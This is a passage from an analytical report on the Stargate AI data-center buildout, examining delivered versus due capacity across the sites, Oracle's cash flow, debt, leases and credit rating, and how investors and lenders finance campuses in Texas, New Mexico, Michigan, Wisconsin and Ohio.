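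The Austin campus could also cause errors. SB Energy is building it, and its first phase will have about 50 megawatts of IT power, but the tenant is a SoftBank affiliate. When it opens, headlines about SB Energy's first data center won't be evidence of new capacity at Milam.

Shackelford County will probably be the first of the five sites to deliver capacity. One complete building there would raise the five-site share from zero to just under 3%, but the first racks would add far less. At Abilene's power per chip, a rack of 72 chips needs about 150 kilowatts, so ten racks would need 1.5 megawatts, or 0.03% of the five sites' planned IT power. The newer racks may need more, but the share would still round to zero.

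### Replacing the pledge with the capacity due by now

A share of the total pledge treats a building promised for 2028 as if it were missing today. To measure lateness, the denominator should include only capacity whose promised date has passed:

share of due capacity = capacity delivered ÷ capacity promised by today's date

Abilene is the only site with capacity due by early December 2026. In September 2025, Oracle expected the remaining seven buildings there to be complete in mid-2026, slightly earlier than the Epoch AI projection usually quoted for the campus. Oracle's date refers to construction, so the chips might reasonably have taken until the end of October. Whether the deadline was mid-2026 or the end of October, all 824 megawatts of IT power are now due. Oracle has confirmed 618 megawatts, or 75%, and the share is 100% if the last two buildings are running.

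The next table shows how the amount due will grow, measured against the companies' original dates. All figures are for IT power.

| Date | Newly due | Total due | Share of the seven sites' plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | All of Abilene | 0.82 GW | 12% |
| End of 2026 | Shackelford's first building | 0.96 GW | 14% |
| March 2027 | Milam County and Lordstown | 2.0 GW | 29% |
| Second half of 2027 | First capacity in Wisconsin and Michigan | No amount stated | – |
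| End of 2028 | The rest, by Epoch AI's projections | About 6.9 GW | 100% |

New Mexico appears only in the last row because Oracle gave no date for it in September 2025. OpenAI gave no amount for Lordstown in 2026, so the table counts it in March 2027. Shackelford's date is for the handover to Oracle, before the chips go in.

If every site were on schedule, about 12% of the planned capacity would be running today. The confirmed 9% is three quarters of that. Most of the remaining 91% is not due yet, and delays could account for only about three percentage points of it.

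Those three points reflect a delay of months. If Abilene's last two buildings finish at the end of December, they will be six months behind Oracle's date for the construction work, or two months behind a date that allows time to install chips.

A stricter analyst might also count Milam's first building as due, because its construction date has passed. No one has published its capacity, but its floor area of 549,000 square feet gives a rough range. Abilene's buildings average about 500,000 square feet and 103 megawatts each, and Shackelford's average about 370,000 square feet and 140 megawatts. At those densities, Milam's first building would have between 110 and 210 megawatts. Including it would cut the confirmed share of due capacity from 75% to between 60% and 66%. This test is probably too harsh, because a finished building still needs chips and OpenAI's own target for the site was March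 2027.

OpenAI presented even that target only as a possibility. pv magazine USA's *SB Energy secures $1 billion from OpenAI and SoftBank* (2026) mentions first deliveries in 2026, but for SB Energy's solar and storage campuses in general, so it doesn't establish a date for Milam.

Whether to count the March 2027 target will soon matter a great deal. If Abilene is full by then and no other site has delivered a meaningful amount, the share of due capacity delivered would be about 40% with the SoftBank sites included and 85% without them. A reader who sees the share fall from near 100% to 40% might think the buildout had suddenly stalled, when a target date that already looked unrealistic in 2026 had passed.

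The share of due capacity also doesn't reflect a site's problems until that site's capacity is due. New Mexico's missing gas supply and Wisconsin's restarted grid application haven't affected it, because no capacity is due at either site yet. The share should be read alongside the expected delays at each site.

### How a new pledge changes the share

The delivered share falls when OpenAI signs another contract, because the total pledged grows. The table below compares Abilene's running capacity with OpenAI's total pledges at the time, treating every pledge as IT power for simplicity.

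| Date | Running | Total pledged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late September 2025 | 103 MW | Nearly 7 GW | 1.5% |
| End of October 2025 | 103 MW | More than 8 GW | 1.3% |
| End of April 2026 | 206 MW | More than 10 GW | 2.1% |
| September 10, 2026 | 618 MW | About 18 GW | 3.4% |

The October total comes from Harlow's *OpenAI Plans to Build Data Center Near Ann Arbor*, and the increase reflects the Michigan campus. The September 2026 total adds the 8-gigawatt Ohio lease but leaves out Georgia, where OpenAI has contracted only for electricity. The series is only approximate because the 2025 totals count planned capacity, while the 2026 totals count secured capacity.

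Over the year, running capacity at Abilene grew sixfold, but the share only slightly more than doubled. The Ohio lease had the largest effect, cutting the share on September 10 by almost half from the 6.2% it would otherwise have been. The lease didn't affect the share of due capacity, because OpenAI doesn't expect the first 800 megawatts in Ohio until 2028. Against the full ledger of about 25 gigawatts, which includes Georgia, the confirmed share is 3.5% in facility power.

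Cancellations raise the share delivered. If Oracle abandoned the New Mexico site, the confirmed share of the seven-site plan would rise from 9% to about 12%, even though OpenAI would have lost the largest of the seven campuses. The safest way to compare shares over time is to keep the original list of sites in the denominator and record additions and cancellations separately.

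## Reading Oracle's accounts for signs of trouble in the buildout

Through November 2026, Oracle's accounts gave no sign that the buildout was stalling, but they left little room for a long delay. Oracle plans to spend $90 billion to $95 billion in fiscal 2027 (June 2026 to May 2027). That at least equals the $90 billion minimum it expects in revenue, and exceeds some forecasts of its revenue. Oracle has also signed leases on data centers it hasn't yet moved into, worth about twice its debt. On November 20, it said its OpenAI contract was fully funded. That is believable if the campuses open roughly on time, because Oracle is counting on cash from the early ones to help pay for the later ones.

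Oracle rents the buildings and normally buys the chips at five of the seven Stargate sites, so a serious delay should eventually show up in its accounts. But some delays make the accounts look better at first.

### Why Oracle pays before OpenAI does

Oracle makes two large commitments, a long lease with the developer and an order for the chips, before it can deliver a campus and charge OpenAI for it. In its annual report for fiscal 2026, Oracle (2026) warned that it could be "locked into multi-year commitments for excess data center space", along with the related spending and financing, if a key customer couldn't pay.

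The leases also outlast the customer contracts, running for 15 to 19 years when the contracts last up to five. Andrew Chang, who leads technology ratings at the credit rating agency S&P, called this an "absolutely key risk", Ranganathan reports. Oracle must find someone to use each building for at least ten years after its first contract ends.

Oracle's best answer to concerns about the buildout is that customers still want its older chips. On Oracle's September 10 earnings call, Magouyrk told analysts that every chip contract that expired during the quarter had been renewed or resold at a price 20% higher. Most of those chips were at least four years old. This is good evidence that old chips can keep bringing in revenue while computing is scarce, but weaker evidence about what would happen if OpenAI gave up several gigawatts at once.

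### A cash timeline for one gigawatt

A rough model shows how much a delay costs. It covers one gigawatt of IT power, with Oracle buying the chips, and rests on these assumptions:

- **Chips:** $26 billion, Epoch AI's estimate for servers and networking, paid in the first year.
- **Rent:** $2 billion a year from the day the developer hands over the campus. Oracle had signed roughly $260 billion of leases by June 2026, according to Euronext, and it expects to add 7 gigawatts over the next few years, according to 财联社's *甲骨文，大涨10%* (2026). Over 17 years, that comes to about $2.2 billion per gigawatt per year.
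- **OpenAI's payments:** $13 billion a year, from a contract worth more than $300 billion over five years for up to 4.5 gigawatts.
- **Electricity, staff and repairs:** $1 billion a year once the chips are running. This is a round guess.
- **Installation:** six months between the handover and OpenAI's first payment.

The model leaves out interest and tax. Year 1 begins on the day the developer was originally due to hand over the campus. The table gives Oracle's running cash balance on the project, in billions of dollars.

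| End of year | On time | Whole project a year late | Chips and lease on time, power a year late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −22 | 0 | −28 |
| 2 | −12 | −22 | −24 |
| 3 | −2 | −12 | −14 |
| 4 | +8 | −2 | −4 |
| 5 | +18 | +8 | +6 |

If the buildout stays on schedule, Oracle spends $28 billion on chips and rent in the first year and gets $6 billion back after running costs. It then gains $10 billion a year and recovers its money early in year 4.

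If the whole project slips by a year before Oracle has paid for chips or begun the lease, Oracle needs the same amount of money a year later. If the chips arrive but the building has no power for a year, Oracle is $12 billion worse off by the end of year 2 than it would have been on schedule, because it loses $13 billion in payments from OpenAI and avoids only $1 billion in running costs. It owes $2 billion a year in rent either way. Oracle reserved the right to delay its lease payments with its force majeure notice in New Mexico, but doing so would offset only a small part of the loss. Installing the chips somewhere else would help much more.

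In November, Oracle borrowed at rates between 7% and 8.65%. At those rates, another $12 billion of debt would add $0.8 billion to $1 billion a year in interest.

The real figures will differ. A campus opens in phases, so Oracle shouldn't have to pay for a full gigawatt of chips before any of them earn money. OpenAI's price per gigawatt is also probably higher than $13 billion a year, since 4.5 gigawatts won't all be running for the full five years. But chip prices have been rising. The model is most useful for comparing delays, and it doesn't work if the customer pays for the chips.

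### Spending, debt and leases

| Figure | Amount | Date or period |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | $55.7 billion | Fiscal 2026 |
| Capital spending, guidance | $90–95 billion | Fiscal 2027 |
| Free cash flow | −$23.7 billion | Fiscal 2026 |
| Free cash flow | −$5 billion | June to August 2026 |
| Debt | $129.5 billion | Mid-2026 |
| Leases not yet begun | About $260 billion | Mid-2026 |
| Contracted revenue | $664 billion | August 31, 2026 |

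Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus its capital spending. In fiscal 2026, Oracle generated $32 billion in cash and spent far more than that on capital projects, so its free cash flow was negative (Oracle, 2026). Its capital spending exceeded its guidance by $5.7 billion, according to *Oracle spent $55.7B on data centres, plans to raise $40B more* (Stan, 2026).

Oracle's spending guidance for fiscal 2027 is at least 60% above the previous year's spending, but its computing capacity may not grow as much. S&P had expected spending of about $60 billion. It attributed most of the increase to more expensive components and new contracts, according to PPC Land.

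Customer prepayments made Oracle's first-quarter free cash flow look better than its underlying business. Finance chief Hilary Maxson told analysts in September that Oracle spent $28 billion on capital projects, or $18 billion after subtracting the prepayments. The prepayments also count toward the record $23 billion of cash from Oracle's operations. Without those prepayments of roughly $10 billion, free cash flow would have been about minus $15 billion instead of minus $5 billion. Oracle can spend the money now, but it has to provide the computing later without being paid again.

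Oracle's balance sheet includes a liability for future rent only on leases that have begun. Leases that Oracle has signed but that haven't begun appear only in the notes, so a reader who looks at the balance sheet alone will miss most of the data centers on order.

CreditSights' *Oracle Lease Commits* reports that Oracle's commitments for those future leases rose from $100 billion to $248 billion in a single quarter. According to the filing quoted by TechRadar, the $248 billion was the total on November 30, 2025, and Oracle expected those leases to begin by fiscal 2028. By the following summer the total had grown only slightly, to about $260 billion. Most of the commitment therefore dates from the autumn when OpenAI and Oracle announced their new sites, although the total covers Oracle's data centers for all customers.

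Oracle will pay the $260 billion in rent over 15 years or more, and payments start only when buildings are ready, so that sum shouldn't simply be added to the $129.5 billion of debt. But the debt alone was already about 4.3 times Oracle's yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization (EBITDA).

### How much of the contracted revenue is OpenAI's

Contracted revenue, or "remaining performance obligations" in accounting terms, is money customers have agreed to pay for services Oracle hasn't yet provided. Oracle's September results give only the total, $664 billion. Wheatley (2026), in *Oracle's stock moves higher on surging cloud infrastructure revenue growth*, attributes almost half of it to a single contract with OpenAI. The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle* puts OpenAI's share of the June total, $638 billion, at roughly half.

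The size of the OpenAI contract supports both estimates. At just over $300 billion, it would be at least 45% of the September total. A fair range for OpenAI's share is 45% to 50%, or $300 billion to $330 billion.

OpenAI's share of Oracle's contracted revenue has probably been falling. A $300 billion contract would have been 57% of the $523 billion total in November 2025, and later growth seems to have come mostly from other customers. That growth makes Oracle somewhat less dependent on OpenAI, but it also makes the total less useful for tracking Stargate.

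Maxson expects Oracle to earn about half of the $664 billion within 36 months. That would average about $110 billion a year, compared with total revenue of $67.4 billion in fiscal 2026. To reach that rate, Oracle would have to open data centers much faster than it has so far.

### Where the money comes from

Oracle has several ways to finance chips it can't buy out of earnings. These methods differ in who bears the loss if a campus is late.

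| Source | How it works | Amounts reported |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds | Investors lend to Oracle for a fixed period | $43 billion of debt in fiscal 2026; about $10 billion in November 2026 |
| Share sales | Investors buy new stock | $5 billion in fiscal 2026; $20 billion in June–August 2026; about $10 billion in November |
| Customer prepayments | A customer pays for chips before Oracle buys them | $75 billion by June 2026, including customer-supplied hardware |
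| Customer-supplied hardware | A customer buys the chips and Oracle installs and runs them | Included in the $75 billion |
| Vendor financing | A supplier lets Oracle pay over time | Not stated |
| Chip leases | An investor buys the chips and rents them to Oracle | Not stated |

Bonds leave the risk with Oracle, which owes interest whether or not the chips are running. New shares don't have to be repaid, but they dilute existing shareholders, and a falling share price makes them an expensive way to raise money. By late October, Oracle's stock had lost about 60% in a year.

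Prepayments and customer-supplied chips protect Oracle best. In the timeline above, they would remove the initial $26 billion and leave Oracle paying mainly for the building and its operation. Oracle would charge less for such a contract, but a delay would tie up the customer's money instead of Oracle's. Oracle signed more than $30 billion of new AI contracts in the June–August quarter, and the great majority of its new contracts work this way. They won't affect its revenue or capital spending until fiscal 2028 or later.

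Oracle doesn't break down the $75 billion by customer, so it isn't clear how much of it helps at Stargate. The default assumption is still that Oracle buys the chips at its Stargate sites.

Vendor financing and chip leases spread the cost of chips over several years. Oracle reportedly discussed chip leases with the investment firm Apollo and the bank Goldman Sachs in October 2026. If an investor bought a gigawatt of chips for $26 billion and wanted repayment over five years with 8% interest, Oracle would owe about $6.5 billion a year. That is less than the $10 billion a year a working campus would bring in after rent and running costs. If the campus had no power, Oracle would still owe the chip payments and the rent but would earn nothing from the campus.

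In June, Oracle expected a net cash outlay of about $70 billion for fiscal 2027, excluding $20 billion to $25 billion of prepayments and timing effects, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. Dolphin Research specifies that the timing effects came from when Oracle pays its manufacturers, not from vendor financing. By October, Oracle's plans did include vendor financing.

### The downgrade and the cost of insuring Oracle's debt

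S&P lowered Oracle's credit rating from BBB to BBB- on July 9, 2026, according to Milwaukee NNS. S&P Global confirmed the downgrade in an advertisement for a webinar. BBB- is the lowest investment-grade rating, so one more cut by S&P would make Oracle's bonds "junk". Oracle would then probably have to pay more to borrow, because many cautious investors avoid junk bonds.

S&P's main concerns were cash and OpenAI. It forecast that Oracle would have a cash deficit of nearly $42 billion in fiscal 2027, up from $24 billion in its previous forecast. It also expected Oracle's adjusted debt to be about four and a half times its earnings, above S&P's limit of four for the BBB rating. S&P called OpenAI a "key credit risk" because without OpenAI, Oracle would have enormous data centers that it couldn't fill. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, by contrast, could use spare capacity for their own services.

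*Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July investors were already pricing Oracle's bonds closer to junk than the rating suggested.

The cost of credit default swaps that insure investors against an Oracle default rose on September 24, after news of the force majeure notice. Peck (2026) reports in *Oracle rekindles the data center debt risks* that Oracle bonds due in 2055 were trading at 77 cents on the dollar. Bonds for data centers where Oracle would be the tenant also fell, but partly recovered the same day.

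A 30-year bond loses value whenever interest rates rise, so a price of 77 cents on the dollar doesn't mean that investors expect to lose 23% in a default. The price move on September 24 is more informative because it followed news about one campus. Even so, it reflects how investors felt about a delay, and they had no better information about the New Mexico site than anyone else.

### What "fully funded" covers

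On October 28, Oracle tried to settle these worries at an investor day in Las Vegas. It forecast that capital spending would peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028, and that free cash flow would turn positive in the six months starting in December 2027, the second half of fiscal 2028. It set a free cash flow target of at least $30 billion for fiscal 2029, a year in which analysts had generally expected negative free cash flow. Oracle's shares rose almost 11%.

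Oracle also promised to raise no more than $20 billion from investors for its fiscal 2027 to 2030 investment cycle. It raised the money within a week. On November 2 it sold 86.2 million shares at $116 each and about $10 billion of bonds with coupons from 7% to 8.65%, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026).

Oracle had told investors in June that it didn't expect to issue more debt in calendar 2026, so the bond sale was a change of plan. The total still matched the roughly $40 billion Oracle had planned to raise in fiscal 2027, since it had sold $20 billion of shares over the summer and the November raise made up the rest. Borrowing earlier than planned may have been sensible with its finances under such scrutiny, but it shows that a statement about funding can be out of date within five months.

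On November 20, Oracle announced that it had "secured all the funding we need to fulfill our contract with OpenAI" and that any reports to the contrary would be wrong. Dina (2026) notes in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* that Oracle posted this a minute after the stock market closed and didn't identify the reports.

The claim covers the money Oracle forecasts it will need from investors. It relies on vendor financing, which Oracle describes as "in place" without giving an amount. It also relies on customers prepaying for chips or supplying them, and on new campuses producing cash on schedule. The $20 billion limit excludes refinancing, so Oracle can still issue bonds to replace old ones.

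Even if the claim is true, a campus could still be stopped because its developer lacks the money to finish the buildings, the campus lacks permission to use power, or OpenAI can't pay. The claim also doesn't mean that Oracle has the cash on hand for all 4.5 gigawatts.

The claim can be checked against S&P's July forecasts, which put Oracle's deficits at nearly $42 billion in fiscal 2027 and about $25 billion in fiscal 2028, according to BondbloX. Dividends add roughly $6 billion a year, so Oracle would need about $79 billion over the two years. It has raised $40 billion.

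That leaves a gap of about $39 billion. Oracle may have started the year with spare cash, since it raised $48 billion in fiscal 2026 against a deficit of $23.7 billion, though it may have used some of the money it raised to repay older debt. Vendor financing could cover much of the rest. S&P made its forecasts before Oracle presented the October plan, so they may have been too pessimistic. But unless they were far off, Oracle needs a lot of money from its suppliers and customers on top of the $40 billion.

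The forecasts conflict less than they seem to. Oracle expects positive cash flow only in the second half of fiscal 2028, so its cash flow for the full year could still be deeply negative. The forecasts differ mainly on how soon the new data centers will start making money.

Critics doubt this. Koharki (2026), in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, argues that S&P was too lenient in July. Ranganathan reports that Colby Stilson, who runs bond investments at Brown Advisory, is wary of relying on future revenue from customers that don't yet generate cash. Maxson replies that each project produces strong free cash flow soon after it starts up. The one-gigawatt timeline supports her if the campus opens on time and the customer pays. The critics are asking what happens if the campus is late or the customer doesn't pay, and a $20 billion raise doesn't answer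 that question.

A single late gigawatt would matter a great deal to Oracle's $30 billion target for fiscal 2029. If the chips sat idle all year, Oracle would miss out on about $12 billion, or 40% of the target. If Oracle postponed buying the chips from fiscal 2028 to fiscal 2029, fiscal 2028 would look $22 billion better, but fiscal 2029 would be $32 billion worse, which would wipe out the target.

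Oracle probably has enough money to keep building through fiscal 2027. I don't treat "fully funded" as evidence about 2028 or later, because the outcome then depends on campuses that don't yet have power.

### What to look for in the next quarterly report

Oracle's next results will cover September to November 2026. Most of the useful figures describe the whole company, so the two rows about individual campuses are the best evidence on Stargate.

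| Figure | Latest value | Delivery speeding up | Delivery stalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity delivered in the quarter | 850 MW | 1 GW or more | Well under 850 MW, or no figure given |
| Abilene, share delivered | 75% | 100% | Still 75% |
| Shackelford County, capacity delivered | None | A stated number of megawatts | First racks postponed |
| Growth in cloud revenue over a year | 62% | Above 71% | Below 65% |
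| Revenue guidance for fiscal 2027 | At least $90 billion | Raised | Lowered |
| Contracted revenue due within 36 months | About half | A larger share | A smaller share |
| Leases not yet begun | About $260 billion | Falls as lease liabilities rise | Start dates move later |

The first row matters most. In June, Magouyrk planned to bring about 1 gigawatt online during the summer quarter, so the record 850 megawatts was 15% short of his plan. In October, Oracle forecast a total of more than 10 gigawatts by the end of May 2028. To bring all 7 additional gigawatts online by then, it must deliver about 1 gigawatt every quarter, starting with the quarter it is about to report.

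That will be hard without New Mexico and Wisconsin. The two campuses should have about 2.7 gigawatts of IT power, nearly 40% of the 7 gigawatts. On the more cautious estimate, Wisconsin won't have full power until April 2029. Unless Oracle is counting on other data centers, the 10-gigawatt forecast is already in doubt.

The revenue thresholds in the table come from Oracle's guidance of 65% to 71% growth in cloud revenue. Its full-year guidance of $90 billion in total revenue is more demanding. Oracle had $19.3 billion in the first quarter, and analysts expected about $21.2 billion in the second. If Oracle met that estimate, the last two quarters would have to average nearly $25 billion each.

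The share of Oracle's contracted revenue due within 36 months can fall even though no campus is late, if Oracle signs large contracts that start in 2028 or later. A fall in the dollar amount due in that period would be more worrying, unless Oracle had earned a lot of it during the quarter.

Oracle's capital spending and free cash flow can be interpreted only together with its deliveries. To meet its guidance, Oracle needs to spend an average of $21 billion to $22 billion a quarter for the rest of the fiscal year. S&P's forecast implies an average cash deficit of about $12 billion a quarter. If spending and deliveries are both high, that would mean the plan is working. If spending is high but deliveries are low, chips could be waiting for buildings or power, although Oracle may also have paid early for the next quarter's chips. Low spending with few deliveries would be the clearest sign of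 a stall, even if the press welcomed the improvement in cash flow.

These figures won't show much about New Mexico or Wisconsin yet. Magouyrk told analysts in September that problems at those sites wouldn't affect the guidance for fiscal 2027. That is to be expected, because neither site was due to deliver any capacity before the fiscal year ends in May 2027. The first company-wide forecast that could reflect those delays is the guidance for fiscal 2028, which Oracle will probably publish in June 2027.

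## Telling a lost backer from a lost site

As of early December 2026, no American Stargate site was known to have stopped because an investor or lender pulled out. Blue Owl didn't fund the Michigan campus, but construction continued with money from Blackstone and PIMCO. Nvidia guaranteed only about half of the Ohio campus, but the date for the first phase didn't change. OpenAI did lose capacity when it gave up the Abilene expansion, but it was the tenant, and the builder stayed. The New Mexico site had its construction funding by the end of 2025 but still has no gas.

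### How the buildings get paid for

Oracle's borrowing pays mainly for chips. The developer finances the buildings separately, usually through a company whose only business is that campus. In Blue Owl's version, according to Construction Owners, this company owns the data center and leases it to Oracle long term. Investors put in their own money, or equity, which takes the first losses if the project fails. Banks provide the rest as a construction loan, secured mainly by Oracle's lease because the rent will repay them. They then try to sell much of the loan to other investors so they have room to lend again.

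In New Mexico, Blue Owl has about $3 billion of equity in the project, according to Reuters' *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026). Oracle's lease helped the developers borrow about $18 billion more from about 20 banks in 2025, Peck reports. The total is $12 billion per gigawatt of the campus's planned IT power, the same as Epoch AI's general cost estimate without servers and networking. The financing therefore looks about right for the buildings and their equipment, but it wouldn't cover the chips, which cost about twice as much as those do.

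The New Mexico lenders depend on Oracle more than on the campus. Reuters' source said Oracle must secure the site's power, pays the debt costs and can't terminate the lease under any circumstances. *$ORCL’s New Mexico Data Center Lease has “Hell-or-High-Water” Terms* (Mark, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Oracle owes rent whether or not the site has power.

On those terms, the force majeure notice saves Oracle very little. Oracle's rent gives Blue Owl a 9% yearly return on its equity during development, which should rise to about 11% on completion. The notice extends the period of lower rent. On $3 billion of equity, the difference is about $60 million a year, and Oracle only postpones paying it, because Blue Owl still gets the higher rent for the full planned term. By comparison, interest on $18 billion would be more than $1 billion a year even at 6%.

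| Site | Equity investors | Debt for the buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene | Crusoe, Blue Owl, Primary Digital Infrastructure | $9.4 billion in loans |
| Doña Ana County | Blue Owl | About $18 billion in loans |
| Saline Township | Related Digital, Blackstone | $14 billion in bonds |
| Shackelford County and Port Washington | Not stated | $38 billion in loans, unconfirmed |
| Milam County | SB Energy's shareholders | Not stated |

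The $38 billion figure comes from SnipVote's *Banks are now trying to offload the AI data center debt* (2026), a pair of AI-written summaries of a news story. The summaries describe one debt package for Oracle-leased construction in Texas and Wisconsin, which fits Vantage's two campuses. The figure needs a better source, but it is plausible for 2.3 gigawatts of IT power.

### From a letter of intent to money spent

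Companies say they have "committed" money at very different stages, so a tracker should record which stage a commitment has reached.

| Stage | What the backer owes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent | Usually nothing until there is a final contract | Nvidia's plan to invest up to $100 billion, September 2025 |
| Agreement not yet executed | Nothing yet | Government funding for the Ohio power plants, December 2026 |
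| Signed, with conditions outstanding | The money, once the conditions are met | Michigan in late April 2026 |
| Closed | The money, on the agreed schedule | Michigan from April 30, 2026 |
| Drawn | Nothing more, because the developer has the money | The part of a construction loan already spent |

The Michigan project passed through two of these stages within a week. On April 24, Blackstone's *Related Digital Announces Financing for $16 Billion Oracle Data Center Project* (2026) announced that the backers had secured the financing. Three days later, Simpson Thacher's *Related Digital and Blackstone Finance $16 Billion Oracle Data Center Project* (2026) still described the closing as subject to conditions. Gibson Dunn (2026) gives the closing date as April 30. Law firms' notices about their deals are often more precise about these stages than the companies' own announcements.

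The last two stages are harder to tell apart from outside. Developers normally draw a construction loan in installments as work proceeds, and lenders can usually refuse an installment if the borrower has broken the terms. A closed loan of $18 billion is therefore a promise to lend up to $18 billion, some of it still undrawn. Lenders rarely publish how much has been drawn, so the best outside evidence is visible construction progress.

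A guarantee doesn't fit on this scale because it can bind the guarantor from the day of signing without ever funding construction. The guarantor pays only if something goes wrong.

### Michigan after Blue Owl

Blue Owl was going to arrange up to $10 billion for the Michigan campus and invest substantial equity. Construction Owners, citing unnamed people, reported that the talks between Blue Owl, Oracle and the lenders collapsed. In Bloomberg's *Oracle Says Blue Owl Not in Michigan Deal, Talks on Track* (December 17, 2025), Oracle instead said that Related Digital had chosen "the best equity partner from a competitive group of options", and that this wasn't Blue Owl.

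Events in the following months fit the first account better. In late January, Bloomberg's *Blackstone Weighs Bigger Role for Oracle’s Michigan Data Center* (2026) reported that other investors had balked at the risks and that Blackstone, an investment firm already in talks to provide equity, was considering lending money too. If several partners had been competing for the deal, Related Digital would hardly have needed one of them to cover a shortfall in lending.

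The replacement took four and a half months, from Oracle's confirmation that Blue Owl was out to the closing on April 30. The debt consists of $14 billion of bonds that pay 7.5% interest and mature in 2045, according to Paul Hastings (2026). That leaves about $2 billion of the $16 billion to come from Related Digital and Blackstone's funds. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, wrote that PIMCO, one of the world's largest bond investors, bought about $10 billion of the bonds. The bonds sold for 98.75 cents on the dollar, Spill reports, so investors wanted only a small discount.

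CRE Daily's *Pimco Dictates Terms on Oracle Data Center Debt Deal* reports that Bank of America and the project's sponsors favored shorter, cheaper borrowing, but PIMCO held out for long bonds that matched Oracle's lease, and got them. The interest comes to just over $1 billion a year, but the project is less exposed if lenders become more cautious. A developer with a short loan has to refinance it within a few years, and a late building or a weaker tenant could make that difficult. When S&P downgraded Oracle ten weeks after the Michigan deal closed, the owners didn't have to refinance.

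Michigan Public's *Saline Township data center* (2026) reported that "major construction" was already under way when the companies announced the bond financing, so other money must have paid for the early work. By autumn the first building was enclosed, and Oracle still expected to begin delivering capacity in the second half of 2027.

The search for money may have caused some delay. Oracle gave that delivery date in June 2026, after the new backers had closed the deal, and there is no earlier public date to compare it with, so a few weeks lost over the winter wouldn't show up in the record.

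### SoftBank, SB Energy and MGX

SoftBank was originally responsible for the whole Stargate venture's finances. It now acts mainly through its subsidiary SB Energy, the developer of the Milam County and Pike County campuses.

When OpenAI and SoftBank each put $500 million into SB Energy in January 2026, the investment firm Ares added $800 million of redeemable preferred equity. Holders of preferred equity get paid before ordinary shareholders, and "redeemable" means SB Energy can or must buy the shares back later. Ares's investment is therefore more like a loan than SoftBank's is.

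The $1.8 billion went to SB Energy, which was developing several campuses, so it shouldn't be listed as funding for Milam County. Even if the company spent it all there, the money would cover less than a fifth of the roughly $10 billion that the buildings should cost at Epoch AI's rate. SB Energy would have to borrow most of the rest, and the January announcement didn't mention a construction loan.

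Borrowing is harder for SB Energy than for Oracle's developers because its tenant is OpenAI, while theirs is Oracle, which still has an investment-grade credit rating. OpenAI expected in July to burn through $278 billion between 2026 and 2030, according to Financial Times reporting cited in 高's *甲骨文180亿AI贷款折价滞销，AI融资链压力浮现*. That makes a 20-year lease from OpenAI weaker security than one from Oracle. OpenAI is also a shareholder in SB Energy, so if OpenAI ran short of money, SB Energy could lose a tenant and a source of equity at the same time.

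MGX, the Abu Dhabi firm that helped supply the venture's first equity, is the hardest of the original partners to trace to a site. It invested directly in OpenAI in the $6.6 billion funding round of October 2024 and took part in later funding, but that money isn't tied to a campus. MGX isn't among the named equity investors at Abilene, New Mexico or Michigan, or among those that invested in SB Energy in 2026. It may hold a stake in a site through funds that don't name their investors, but without evidence of one, MGX should stay in the ledger as a founding investor with no site. Its absence from these deals doesn't show that it withdrew, because it never publicly took on a particular campus.

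### Nvidia's two promises

In a September 2025 letter of intent, Nvidia planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI itself, in stages, as OpenAI deployed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy $1.5 billion of shares in a different company, SB Energy, to support the Ohio campus. The second deal doesn't show how much of the $100 billion OpenAI will receive. Nvidia never assigned that money to particular sites, so no site loses its funding if the full amount doesn't come.

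The guarantee is the more important part of the August deal. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*, describes it as covering "land, power and shell", meaning a building with electricity but no chips. Nvidia cut its initial commitment to the first 4.25 gigawatts, with an option on the rest.

Deutscher, citing the Wall Street Journal, writes that Nvidia will cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and SB Energy can't find another tenant. If SB Energy has to sell the site, Nvidia will make up any shortfall in the site's value, up to $105 billion. That $105 billion doesn't belong in any total of Stargate investment, since Nvidia will pay nothing if OpenAI keeps paying its rent.

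The guarantee protects the lenders better than it protects OpenAI's capacity. If OpenAI stopped paying and another company took over the lease, the lenders would get their money and the campus would run, but its capacity would no longer count toward OpenAI's total.

Nvidia's smaller commitment shouldn't affect the capacity due by 2030, which the guarantee still covers. The remaining 3.75 gigawatts are less secure. Unless Nvidia uses its option, SB Energy will have to find lenders willing to rely on OpenAI alone.

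Funding the power supply may be a more immediate problem in Ohio. SB Energy plans a $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion of transmission lines. On December 5, *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) listed the government funding agreement for the power plants as not yet executed. Nvidia's guarantee helps with the campus but doesn't complete that agreement.

### New Mexico's loan at 90 cents

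On September 18, 2026, banks including Santander and Jefferies were privately quoting 89 to 91 cents on the dollar for about $18 billion of Oracle-linked loans financing Project Jupiter, the New Mexico campus. 钛媒体's *甲骨文180亿美元数据中心债务因地方反对而承压* notes that healthy debt normally trades near full value. The quoted prices valued the loans at $16.0 billion to $16.4 billion, so banks that sold their whole share at those prices would lose about a tenth of it.

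The discount didn't take $2 billion away from the builders, because the banks had already committed the $18 billion. Selling a loan changes who collects the repayments. If buyers offer only 90 cents on the dollar, the selling bank takes the loss, and the developer can still draw the agreed amount if it meets the loan's conditions. A stalled sale doesn't release the banks from their commitment either. The Financial Times reports that they have ended up holding more Oracle-linked debt than they planned.

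Local opposition, which 钛媒体 puts in its headline, is one explanation for the discount. By then the state had refused the gas pipeline's route twice. But if the lease terms are as reported, Oracle has to pay even if the gas never comes, so a buyer would worry about the pipeline mainly for any effect on Oracle. Oracle's weaker credit was probably the bigger cause. The banks agreed the loan in late 2025, before the S&P downgrade, and a buyer in September 2026 would want a better return for the extra risk, even on a campus that was on schedule.

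The Texas and Wisconsin package supports the same conclusion, if the SnipVote summaries are right that banks had been unable to sell it for more than six months. Shackelford County has no clear delay, so trouble at the site can't explain the lack of buyers for its share. The summaries also mention banks reaching their limits on AI lending, which may lead them to sell good loans at a discount.

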